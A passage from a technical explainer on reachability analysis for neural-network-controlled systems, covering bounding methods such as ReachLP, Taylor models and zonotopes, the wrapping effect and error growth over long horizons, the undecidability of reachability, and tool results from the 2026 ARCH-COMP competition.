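Composition is simplest for a linear plant. The method of Everett and colleagues, known as ReachLP, computes each new set as follows:

1. Bound the network over the current set with two linear functions, one below it and one above.
2. For each side of the next set, choose whichever function pushes the state furthest in that direction.
3. Substitute that function into the plant's equation, which leaves a single linear function of the current state.
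4. Maximize it over the current set, which is a linear program.

Step 2 uses the lower function to find the upper limit on the battery's frequency, because drawing less power leaves the frequency higher. Substituting this function gives Δf − 0.01·(40·Δf − 0.5) = 0.6·Δf + 0.005. Its maximum is 0.125 Hz at Δf = 0.2, the same value found earlier.

ReachLP is faster than a related method for linear plants that Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reach-SDP*. Reach-SDP describes the activation functions by quadratic constraints and finds each set by semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices that takes much more computation. Its sets are tighter than ReachLP's when neither method splits the starting region. But ReachLP is fast enough to run on many pieces of the region, which can give tighter bounds than running Reach-SDP on the whole. With splitting, Everett and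 colleagues cut the excess width to a fifth of Reach-SDP's in 1/150 of the computing time. In an earlier version of the work, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) used more of the saved time for splitting and reported a tenfold reduction in half of Reach-SDP's time.

A nonlinear plant's response to an action depends on its state, so the substitution is no longer exact. Jafarpour and colleagues handle this by bounding the plant's slopes (how fast its equations change with each state and each action) over the current box. They proved that composition never gives a wider tube than the face method for linear plants, but this guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear plants because the slope bounds are imprecise.

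A test on a bicycle model shows the tradeoff. The model has four states, and its controller is a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to steer the bicycle around an obstacle. The range method was the fastest but gave loose sets. The face method was more accurate and took only slightly longer. Composition was notably slower and gave the tightest sets of the three over short horizons, but it deteriorated over longer ones as the slope bounds loosened. The overlap of the face and composition sets was better than either alone.

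The face method needs little computation to build a tube. At each moment the tool finds the fastest outward velocity on each face and moves the face at that speed, so a plant with n states needs only 2n equations and one network bound per time step.

In discrete time, a state can jump out of the box from the interior, so checking the faces is no longer enough. But the plant and controller can be conveniently composed. Li and colleagues give the verifier the whole closed-loop map g(x) = f(x, π(x)) as one computation, with the plant's equations acting as extra layers after the network. Terms from the plant and the controller can then cancel during the backward pass, just as terms within the network do.

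**Taylor models.** Two linear functions cannot follow a curve. A Taylor model can, because it consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, chosen so that the true function always lies in p(x) + I. The battery's band is a Taylor model of the simplest kind, with the polynomial 40·Δf and the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. Writing Δf₀ for the starting deviation, the frequency is

- 0.6·Δf₀ + [−0.005, 0.005] after one step
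- 0.36·Δf₀ + [−0.008, 0.008] after two steps

These formulas give the same limits as the tube computed earlier, ±0.125 and ±0.080 Hz, but they also show which later states go with which starting states. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls this a functional over-approximation, whereas a range over-approximation encloses the states without linking them to where they began. The paper finds that functional methods work better with large starting regions, nonlinear plants and long horizons. The drawback is that they require computing with large polynomials. For example, a general cubic in six variables has 84 terms.

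A polynomial zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope by allowing products and powers of the coefficients. With one coefficient e, for example, the points (e, e²) trace a curve, which an ordinary zonotope cannot represent. Shared coefficients let the set record how the action depends on the state. Wang and colleagues still class polynomial zonotopes as range over-approximations, because the coefficients are not the starting state's own variables.

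*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) goes further by giving each source of uncertainty a label that persists around the whole loop. These labels preserve linear dependencies between the plant and the controller. Limiting their number keeps the computation manageable but makes the results somewhat less precise.

### What the tools carry from step to step

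A tool can lose precision when it applies the controller's bound to the plant and when it passes its result to the next step. ReachLP, for example, composes the controller and plant within a step, then encloses the result in a box or polytope (a region with flat sides), which discards the link to the starting state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* calls step-by-step computation "concrete" and contrasts it with "symbolic" analysis, which encodes several steps in one optimization problem and so needs no intermediate sets.

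*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools that took part in this year's friendly competition for closed loops with neural controllers: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The table also includes the three tools already discussed.

| Tool | How it bounds the network | What it uses to carry the plant's states forward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | Quadratic constraints | Outer sets from semidefinite programs |
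| ReachLP | Two linear functions | Boxes or polytopes |
| immrax | Two linear functions | Boxes, or polytopes in a newer method |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear functions | Taylor models combined with those functions |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models, layer by layer | Taylor models in the starting state and time |

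CORA's approach comes from *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022). *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) introduced a toolbox of the same name that runs interval methods like those described above on graphics processors. The toolbox can also compute how the bounds change with the network's weights, so the bounds can be used in training.

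Using a rich set for the plant doesn't help much if the tool converts it to a box before analyzing the network. Published accounts disagree about which tools do this. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* criticizes earlier combinations of Taylor models and linear network bounds (citing POLAR and CROWN-Reach) for typically passing only intervals between the two parts. Sasaki and colleagues, who include CROWN-Reach's developers, write that the tool combines the two symbolically, and Wang and colleagues describe POLAR-Express as keeping track of dependencies through the network and across steps. The developers' accounts are probably the better guide to their own current software. A modeler can check any tool by running it on a linear loop with a known answer, such as the battery's. If the first step gives ±0.285 Hz instead of ±0.125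 Hz, the tool has lost the dependence of the action on the state.

The paper that makes the criticism avoids intervals by requiring the network's upper and lower linear bounds to have the same slope. Two parallel bounds already form a linear Taylor model, so they can pass to the plant without conversion. However, they fit the network more loosely, as ordinary zonotopes do.

### Actions held between samples

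In the three-method example, the controller responded continuously to the state. Most digital controllers instead measure the state at fixed intervals and hold each action until the next measurement (a zero-order hold). In the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, the interval ranges from 0.02 seconds for a double pendulum to 1 second for a docking spacecraft.

Holding the action constant between updates can make a stable loop unstable. If we ignore the ±0.5 MW margin, the invented battery draws 40 MW per hertz of deviation, and each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the controller updated its action a sixth as often, each action would last six times as long, and the factor would be 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. A deviation of 0.2 Hz would become −0.28 Hz by the next update. With continuous feedback, the same controller would bring the deviation smoothly to zero. A bound computed for continuous feedback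 therefore need not hold for a controller that updates only at intervals.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability* represents a hold by treating the action as an extra state whose rate of change is zero, so the action stays linked to the state that produced it. It also covers the states between measurements by dividing the interval into shorter pieces. Jafarpour and colleagues note that the face method extends easily to a hold, while composition needs an additional bound on the error the delay introduces.

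Currently, immrax supports only continuous feedback. Its developers therefore analyzed the 2026 competition benchmarks without the hold, so its results are for slightly different systems than the other tools' results. For a battery whose controller acts at discrete times, a modeler would need a tool that represents the hold, or a separate argument that the time between actions is short enough for the hold not to matter.

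### Why no tool can be exact in every case

Better sets reduce the excess width, but no algorithm can eliminate it for every system. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that whether a closed loop can ever get from a given set of starting states to a given set of target states is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in finite time for every system. The result holds even for the trivial plant P(x, u) = u, whose next state is the controller's action.

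The proof builds a network that acts as a computer. It starts from a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two counters holding whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is already zero, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. These machines are simple, but no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it ever reaches its STOP line.

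Schilling and Zimmermann construct a ReLU network that performs one step of any such machine. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their next values. For each line ℓ, a few units detect whether the machine is on that line. One formula that does this for a whole number p is

ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

which equals 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. If the detector outputs 1, another group of units carries out the instruction on that line. If it outputs 0, they copy the three inputs unchanged. Subtracting 1 without going below zero is itself a ReLU operation, max(0, c − 1). A machine with k lines, including STOP, has k − 1 of these groups, and k − 2 of them merely copy their inputs. Adding up all the groups and subtracting k − 2 copies of the input leaves exactly the machine's next state.

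The trivial plant passes that state back to the network, so running the closed loop simulates the machine. The loop reaches the STOP line if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that always solved the reachability problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The construction needs only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs can grow with the machine.

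The theorem depends on an unlimited number of steps. Over a fixed horizon, a ReLU network with a linear plant turns a flat-sided region into finitely many flat-sided regions, so the exact set is computable in principle, though the number of pieces may be enormous. Repeating this over longer and longer horizons will eventually find a reachable target, but the search may run forever if the target is unreachable. Physical limits on the states do not automatically remove this difficulty. As Schilling and Zimmermann recount, Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved a similar result for networks whose units cannot exceed 1, where the endless digits of a fraction can serve as a counter.

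Some systems still have safety proofs that cover all time, such as the invariant boxes above. But no algorithm can confirm the safety of every safe system, so most tools cover a fixed time horizon and compute bounds that are somewhat too wide at each step.

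## How does the error grow as the horizon lengthens?

A behavior envelope covers a single evaluation of the controller, so it doesn't widen with time. A tube of future states often does, because each step starts from the set the last one produced. If that set contains a state the system can't reach, the next set has to contain every state that could follow from it. Over a long horizon, this excess can shrink, add up or multiply.

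### The wrapping effect

Take a system with two state variables that rotates every point by 45° around the origin at each step. Undamped oscillations behave like this in suitable units. When a generator swings against the rest of the grid, for example, a deviation in its angle becomes a deviation in its speed, then a deviation in its angle again.

Suppose the initial set is the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, and each step rotates it by 45° about the origin. After one step, the true set is the same square with its corners on the axes, √2 from the origin. A tool that stores sets as boxes with sides parallel to the axes has to enclose it in a square √2 times as wide. At the next step, the tool rotates this larger square and encloses the result in the same way. Eight steps make a full turn and bring every point back to where it started, but the computed square is now (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as theokay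 original, a growth called the wrapping effect.

In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) give |cos θ| + |sin θ| as the factor by which each enclosure multiplies the width after a turn of any angle θ. The factor is largest at 45°, but smaller turns increase the width more over a full rotation because it takes more of them.

| Turn per step | Steps in a full turn | Growth per step | Growth over a full turn |
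|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 1.414 | 16 |
| 10° | 36 | 1.158 | about 200 |
| 1° | 360 | 1.017 | about 480 |

Damping doesn't necessarily stop the error from growing. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step rotates the state by 45° and scales it by 0.85, while an unknown input of size at most ε pushes each coordinate by up to ε/2. The true state stays within 4.7ε of the origin. But the shrinking and the wrapping together multiply the box's width by 0.85 × 1.414 = 1.2 at each step, and after 50 steps its half-width is about 23,000ε.

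That paper is about networks that read long sequences, but a linear plant under linear feedback follows the same kind of recurrence. Xie and Alanwar also show that re-enclosing the reachable states in a box at each step loses no precision if the matrix that advances the state is known exactly and has no negative entries, or if each state evolves independently of the others. For oscillating pairs of states, a disk is better than a box because rotation doesn't change its shape. With a known rotation, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times the distance from its center to the farthest reachable state, however long the horizon. No constant bounds that ratio for every horizon if the rotation is uncertain.

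### A recurrence for the width

Let w(k) be the width of the computed set after k steps. Suppose that each step multiplies the width by at most L and adds at most e. The factor L combines the stretching or shrinking of the dynamics with the growth from wrapping. The constant e covers width that appears however small the set is, for example from disturbances or from slack in the bounds on the network. Then

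w(k+1) ≤ L·w(k) + e

Two steps give L²·w(0) + L·e + e, and k steps give

w(k) ≤ Lᵏ·w(0) + e·(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

when L is not 1. When L = 1, the bound is w(0) + k·e. With w(0) = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the bounds are:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 0.42 | 23.4 |

When L is below 1, the width tends toward e/(1 − L). For L = 0.9 this limit happens to equal the starting width, so the width stays constant. When L is above 1, extra precision extends the usable horizon only slightly. Halving both w(0) and e halves every later width, but at L = 1.1 about seven more steps of growth undo that reduction.

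L depends as much on how the tool encloses the sets as on the physical system. In the invented battery example, using the slanted band changes the width of the frequency range from w to 0.6·w + 0.01 at each step, and the width settles at 0.025 Hz. Using only the controller's output range, the same battery on the same grid gives 1.4·w + 0.01. If the band also held on wider regions, the output range would reach the 10 MW actuator limit on the second step, and the width would then grow by 0.2 Hz per step. After ten steps, the deviation would lie within ±0.014 Hz using the slanted band and ±1.2 Hz using the output range.

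The stable two-state system from the previous section behaves similarly. Its true motion decays at least as fast as e^(−3t). The boxes shrink roughly as e^(−1.4t) with the composition method and as e^(−t) with the face method, but grow as e^(2t) with the range method. An enclosure that grows exponentially is therefore not evidence that the system is unstable.

### Contraction bounds

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, proved a continuous-time version of this recurrence for the face method. Let r(t) be the greatest distance from an actual trajectory to the sides of the computed box. Then

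r(t) ≤ e^(ct)·r(0) + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c)·(ℓᵤ·δᵤ + ℓ_w·δ_w)

Here δᵤ is the largest error in the bounds on the network, and δ_w is the largest distance between the actual disturbance and its assumed limits. The constants ℓᵤ and ℓ_w measure how strongly the actions and the disturbances move the sides of the box. The rate c has the same role as L, so over a time Δt the width changes by a factor of at most e^(cΔt).

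We find c from the equations for the speed of each side of the box. In each equation, we add the coefficient of that side's own position to the absolute values of the coefficients of the other sides. The largest such sum anywhere in the region is c. In the two-state example, the face method gives −2 + 1 = −1 for one state and −5 + 4 = −1 for the other, so c = −1. When c is negative, the effect of the initial uncertainty decays and the remaining terms stay bounded.

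The sign matters because a more common way of bounding growth discards it. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, whatever the direction. From the Lipschitz constants of the plant and network, Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, derive a limit on how far two trajectories can separate within one control step of length t. They multiply the initial distance by

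(1 + Lᵤ·Lₙ·t)·e^(Lₓ·t)

where Lₓ and Lᵤ describe the plant's sensitivity to its state and to the action, and Lₙ is the network's constant. This factor is never below 1, so it cannot show that a set shrinks.

Computing c is usually hard for a real network. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simpler upper limit, the plant's own rate plus ℓᵤ times a Lipschitz constant for the network's bounds. In the two-state example this is −1 + 6 = 5, although the true value of c is −1. Much like the range method, the simple limit treats all of the controller's gain as harmful. The theorem also assumes that the controller acts continuously, without holding its action between measurements.

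### Several steps at once

Symbolic analysis, the alternative to enclosing the set after every step, can avoid some of this growth. In the rotating example, enclosing the set after every second step removes the wrapping, because two 45° turns map the square onto itself. But with 1° turns, taking ten steps at once only reduces the growth over a full rotation from a factor of 480 to 200. A tool would have to take 90 steps at once to remove the growth.

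*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* builds on a forward method from *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025). That method encloses each nonlinear function in the plant between two surfaces made of flat pieces, then encodes the plant and the network together as a mixed-integer program. For a single step, the solver minimizes and maximizes each state variable, which gives a box. For two steps, the program contains two copies of the plant and the network, joined by variables for the state in between. These variables make the second step start exactly where the first one ended.

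This precision takes a lot of computation because every copy of the network adds its own switch variables. If 50 units are unstable at each step, a ten-step program has 500 switch variables, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with that number in the worst case. FABRIC therefore limits how many steps it joins. For a 50-step problem with a model car, it covers the first 47 steps in four symbolic runs of ten steps and one of seven.

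For the last three steps, FABRIC works backward from the unsafe states, computing a set that contains every state from which the car could reach them in that time. If none of the forward sets overlaps the unsafe states, and the last one doesn't overlap the backward set either, the car is safe. To prove that the car reaches its goal, FABRIC instead needs a set of states from which the car is certain to get there.

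The table compares purely forward analysis with the combined strategy for proving both safety and arrival at the goal. Each range covers three controller sizes.

| System | States | Steps | Forward only (seconds) | Forward and backward (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating actuator (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 2–3 | 17–26 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 1,158–2,928 | 521–793 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 5,823–7,223 | 10,808–14,841 |

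Forward analysis of a six-state aircraft over ten steps took between an hour and a half and two hours. Working backward made the car analysis at least twice as fast but roughly doubled the time for the aircraft. The extra time went into proving that the aircraft reaches its goal. Proving safety alone took the combined strategy 3,459 to 4,182 seconds (about 58 to 70 minutes), less than forward analysis needed.

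*Closing the Loop* tries to keep the links between steps without the mixed-integer programs. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, represents the whole horizon as one graph and carries linear bounds through it on a graphics processor. If the result is too loose, it can split the starting region, a unit in any copy of the controller, or a state at an intermediate time. Linear bounds lose precision at every nonlinear operation over the horizon, so unrolling the loop does not necessarily give tighter bounds than analysing it step by step. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, cite earlier work that set out the conditions the bounding method must meet for unrolling to be tighter.

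Joining steps also leaves gaps in time. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) computes the reachable set m steps ahead in one calculation, but this alone covers only every m-th step. To cover the rest, the method also has to compute the sets 1 to m − 1 steps ahead.

Zhang and colleagues' tool, DeepNNC, avoids intermediate sets by treating the state at a chosen time as a function of the starting state. It simulates from selected starting states and uses Lipschitz constants to bound the outcomes between them, adding points until the bounds are within a set tolerance. On their benchmarks, it ran on average 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0, a tool based on Taylor models. But each extra state variable adds another nested search, and the bounds are sound only if the tool's estimated Lipschitz constants are large enough.

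### Faster controllers can be harder to verify

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found that the usual analysis can give better results for a controller that updates less often, although engineers usually expect more frequent updates to improve performance. They studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second, steered by a network that estimates its position and heading from camera images. A second network generated the images, so the analysis could treat the steering angle as a function of the aircraft's state and two variables for changes in the surroundings.

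The researchers divided the state space into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle, moved the aircraft forward by one control period, and recorded every cell that the resulting set touched. They then identified the cells from which the aircraft was certain to stay on the runway.

| Control updates | Cells verified as safe |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
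| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous, new method | 84% |
| Continuous, new method with wider margins | 83% |

The fall to zero comes from the analysis, since nothing suggests that the aircraft steers worse with fresher images. At 100 updates per second, the aircraft rolls only 5 cm between updates, but the analysis counts a whole cell as reached if the computed set touches any part of it. This rounding doesn't shrink in proportion to the time step, and it happens 100 times as often as with one update per second.

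Under the recurrence, frequent updates can make the bounds wide even when the system is contracting. Suppose that widths shrink by a factor of e^(−t) over t seconds, and that each step adds 0.01 to the width, however short the step is. The width then settles at 0.016 with one update per second and at 1.0 with 100 updates per second.

The new method assumes that the controller acts continuously, with the steering angle always a function of the aircraft's current state, so the number of enclosures no longer depends on the update rate. For each cell, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs and added a margin to cover the difference between the two. This turns the closed loop into ordinary differential equations with a bounded disturbance, which the tool CORA can analyze without stopping at each update.

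The 84% figure is sound only if the margins are wide enough. The researchers tried to confirm the margins with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but the tools gave no answer for about 80% of the cells, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per question. Most of the remaining cells passed, and a few had counterexamples that exceeded the margin by around 5%. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the verified share to 83%, but the tools still had not confirmed most of the wider margins. The study is good evidence that the explosion at high frequencies is avoidable, but it does not prove that this aircraft is safe. An analyst with a digital controller would also have to account for the hold between updates.

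### Changing the shape or splitting the set

Entesari and Fazlyab distinguish two sources of excess width. Shape mismatch arises when the chosen shape cannot fit the true set, and propagation error arises when the bounds on the dynamics are loose. The excess width for the rotating square comes only from shape mismatch, so a shape that rotates with the square would be exact.

Their method lets the sides of a polytope turn in this way. If the rows of a matrix C give the directions that the sides face, and a layer multiplies the state by W, the new directions are the rows of CW⁻¹, or of C times a generalized inverse if W is not invertible. The method passes the directions through the plant and the network, adjusting for the activation functions. It then uses branch and bound over the original starting box to find how far out each side must lie. The method applies to linear plants with ReLU controllers.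 Each added step makes the unrolled network deeper.

Taylor-model tools can also use a remedy called shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial part of the model enough to absorb the leftover interval. Later steps can then track that width as part of the polynomial. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) warns that the simple box version tends to introduce significant error when there are many variables. The paper studies controllers that run gradient descent to choose each action, so the values inside the computation become extra states. It limits the error by shrink wrapping the physical and computational states separately.

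Splitting attacks the starting width. Since the growth is exponential when L is above 1, the timing and location of the splits matter. The algorithm of Harapanahalli and colleagues repeats the following steps for every box in every control interval:

1. Move the box forward through a fraction of the interval and measure how much it has grown.
2. Use this growth to estimate the width at the end of the interval.
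3. If the estimate is below a chosen limit, finish the interval.
4. Otherwise, go back to the start of the interval, halve the box along every axis, and repeat the steps for each piece.

Bounding the network usually takes most of the computing time, so the user can choose to reuse a large box's network bounds for the smaller boxes split from it. In the researchers' tests on a four-state vehicle over five control intervals, one setting of the algorithm cut both the running time and the volume of the final set by about 15% compared with splitting only at the start. Another cut the time by 38% but made the final set 23% larger. On a two-state linear benchmark, they report a 33% gain in accuracy in a quarter of the time that leading splitting methods needed.

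These savings help, but halving a box's width in all four dimensions still produces 16 boxes and gains about seven steps at L = 1.1, unless the growth rate is also lower on the smaller boxes.

### Polynomials that fit the whole set

Polynomial methods slow the growth by recording how later states depend on earlier ones. *ReachNN* (2019) gives an early example, using a controller with two hidden layers of 20 units. With interval bounds on the controller, the sets grew past the tool's tolerance within 25 steps, while polynomial bounds stayed tight enough to prove the required property.

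Most such tools use Taylor polynomials, which match a function closely at the center of a set. In another 2026 paper, *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar replace them with Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole set. The choice matters for functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a common activation function. The sigmoid is smooth for every real x, but it becomes infinite at the complex numbers ±iπ. A Taylor series around zero converges only as far out as the nearest such point, a distance of π. On the interval from −4 to 4, adding terms makes the approximation worse:

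| Degree of polynomial | Largest Taylor error | Largest Chebyshev error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

The sigmoid itself only varies between 0 and 1, so a Taylor error of 2.1 is already useless.

In closed loops, the gains from using Chebyshev rather than Taylor polynomials are much smaller. Xie and Alanwar measured the widest starting set that each method could carry to the end of the horizon, using polynomials of degree 4. For the TORA cart, Chebyshev polynomials allowed a starting set 1.34 times as wide with a sigmoid controller and 1.67 times as wide with a tanh controller. For an adaptive cruise control system, the ratio was 1.05. The two methods gave identical results on plants with purely polynomial equations, and their results matched to eight digits on the published benchmarks they tried at standard starting sizes. Xie and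 Alanwar's first experiments showed larger gains on some systems, but those gains shrank when they improved the Taylor method.

The difference between the Taylor and Chebyshev methods matters most near the point where one fails. On an oscillator with nonlinear damping, the Taylor sets blew up at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev sets lasted the full horizon. Failure can also come suddenly. On the TORA cart with the sigmoid controller, from a starting set 82 times the published width, the two methods stayed within 10% of each other for five control steps. By step 9 the Taylor set was 3.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev set, and at step 10 it passed the threshold for failure. Splitting can prevent the Taylor method from failing, but on the damped oscillator it took between 1.4 and 3 times as many runs to match the Chebyshev results. All these guarantees are for a discrete-time version of each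 plant, so covering the continuous motion would require an additional error bound.

Wrapping still limits both kinds of polynomial, because the tool stores the approximation errors in an axis-aligned box and rebuilds that box at every step. In tests with high-degree polynomials, both methods' computed sets exploded once the box was about 1 unit wide, even though some of the true sets eventually contracted to a point. Xie and Alanwar propose storing the errors in coordinates that can rotate with the set, but leave this to future work.

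## What can current tools bound, and what makes a controller easier to bound?

The annual ARCH-COMP competition is one way to compare what current tools can bound. In the eighth round, whose results Sasaki and colleagues published in July 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. The computed bounds were still too loose for proofs on several benchmarks.

The competition's controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 actions sent to the plant. Tools that analyze a network in isolation have proved properties of a much larger one, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A battery controller with six inputs would fit within the competition's range, but most grid models have more than 12 states, the most of any plant in the competition.

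The table covers three of the tools on nine of the benchmarks. A time on its own means the tool proved the required property in that many seconds.

| Benchmark | States | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| TORA cart, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9 | 3 | 66 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
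| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | violation found | violation found | violation found |

The tools differ most on the quadrotor. From any starting point in a box that extends 0.4 units either side of zero in three positions and three velocities, its controller must bring the aircraft to a set altitude and hold it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the box into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach proved it only for a box 100 times narrower in each of the six dimensions. That run took 10 seconds, but covering the original box would take a trillion such runs.

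The order changes on the double pendulum. CORA could neither prove nor disprove the property, while CROWN-Reach proved it with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72. An analyst with a new controller therefore has good reason to try more than one tool, and should expect to spend time on settings, since the tools' developers chose theirs separately for each benchmark.

Researchers have bounded larger plants outside the competition. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* bounds a ten-joint robot arm with 40 states and six linked quadrotors with 72, each over 100 steps. For the quadrotors, the computed position ranges averaged 1.37 times the width of the ranges found with 100,000 samples, and the computation took 0.2 seconds. For the position of the arm's tip, the ratio was between 1.7 and 2 without splitting and about 1.5 with 512 pieces.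 Sampling underestimates the true range, so the real excess is smaller than these ratios suggest. The tests are better evidence of how large a plant a tool can handle than of how large a controller it can handle.

### "Unknown" does not mean unsafe

A tool can prove the property, find a violation, or do neither. A single trajectory is enough to establish a violation, but ordinary simulation has rounding and integration errors. CORA and JuliaReach therefore enclose the trajectory in a computed set and check that the whole set violates the property. All three tools in the table found violations for the airplane within seven seconds.

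"Unknown" means that the computed set was too wide to prove the property and that the tool found no violation. CORA returned "unknown" for the double pendulum and JuliaReach did for the quadrotor, although other tools proved both systems safe. Simulation can settle some cases that the computed set leaves open. In a drone experiment from *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, the computed set touched an obstacle, and a million simulations produced seven collisions, which prove that the drone can crash.

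No tool has settled the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states it computed grew very large over the 40-second horizon. JuliaReach could prove that the speed limit would hold only after halving the range of starting speeds.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit being a nonlinear function of the state. The starting box also leaves little room for error. Its fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s, and the limit at the box's closest point to the target is 0.403 m/s, so a bound less than 2% too wide would cross the limit. Halving the starting speeds lowers the fastest to 0.198 m/s. The narrow margin in the original box does not explain why CORA's set exploded.

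Cart-pole, in which a cart balances a pole by moving back and forth, is hard for a different reason. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps, ten times as many as in any benchmark in the table. The pole's angle starts anywhere within ±0.1 radians and must end within ±0.001, so the computed set has to shrink a hundredfold while the tool encloses it hundreds of times. CORA was the only tool with a reported proof, and only for a starting box reduced to 40% of its width in each dimension, or about 2.6% of its volume.

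### The verdict depends on the model

In the single-pendulum problem, the controller has half a second to bring the pendulum's angle below 1 radian. Three of the four tools proved that it always does when each action is held for 0.05 seconds between measurements. The fourth, immrax, analyzed the loop with continuous feedback and found a starting state from which the controller takes too long. Both results can be correct because they apply to different control loops.

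Results on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark, are also sensitive to assumptions about people. Its networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot then chooses among several accelerations. The aircraft should stay safe whatever the pilot chooses, but some tools cannot cover every choice efficiently. The organizers therefore let tools assume that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety with the middle acceleration and found a violation with the worst one. Anyone using a published "verified" result needs to know which version of the system the tool analyzed.

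### Changes since 2025

Manzanas Lopez (2025) reported results for the same 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. A fifth tool, NNV, took part that year but not in 2026. For the four tools that took part in both years, the lists of proved, violated and unknown cases are essentially unchanged.

The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach's developers reworked its Taylor-model code, which cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 and on the TORA cart with the ReLU controller from 232 seconds to 66. A few of its other runs slowed slightly. CORA's time on the quadrotor went from 30 to 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach's stayed close to an hour. The tools may have improved in ways that these benchmarks cannot measure, and Sasaki and colleagues call for harder benchmarks with larger networks and richer plants.

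### Two controllers for the same task

One benchmark tests how much the controller matters. A simulated robot must drive around an obstacle and reach a goal region within six seconds, making 30 decisions in that time. The organizers supply two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The other comes from a form of it that uses sets of states instead of single states.

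| Tool | Ordinary training (seconds) | Training on sets (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 | 22 |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result | 33 |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the controller trained on sets than on the ordinary one, and needed repeated splitting only for the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the one trained on sets. The two networks are the same size, so size cannot explain the difference. This is only one pair of controllers, and CORA's developers helped create the training method, but tools from other groups also did better on the controller trained on sets.

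One reason that controllers of the same size can differ so much is that the width of a bound depends on a network's weights as well as its behavior. An earlier example was the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), whose true range is [0, 1] for x between −1 and 1. Interval propagation gives [−1, 2]. Now consider

1 − ReLU(−x)

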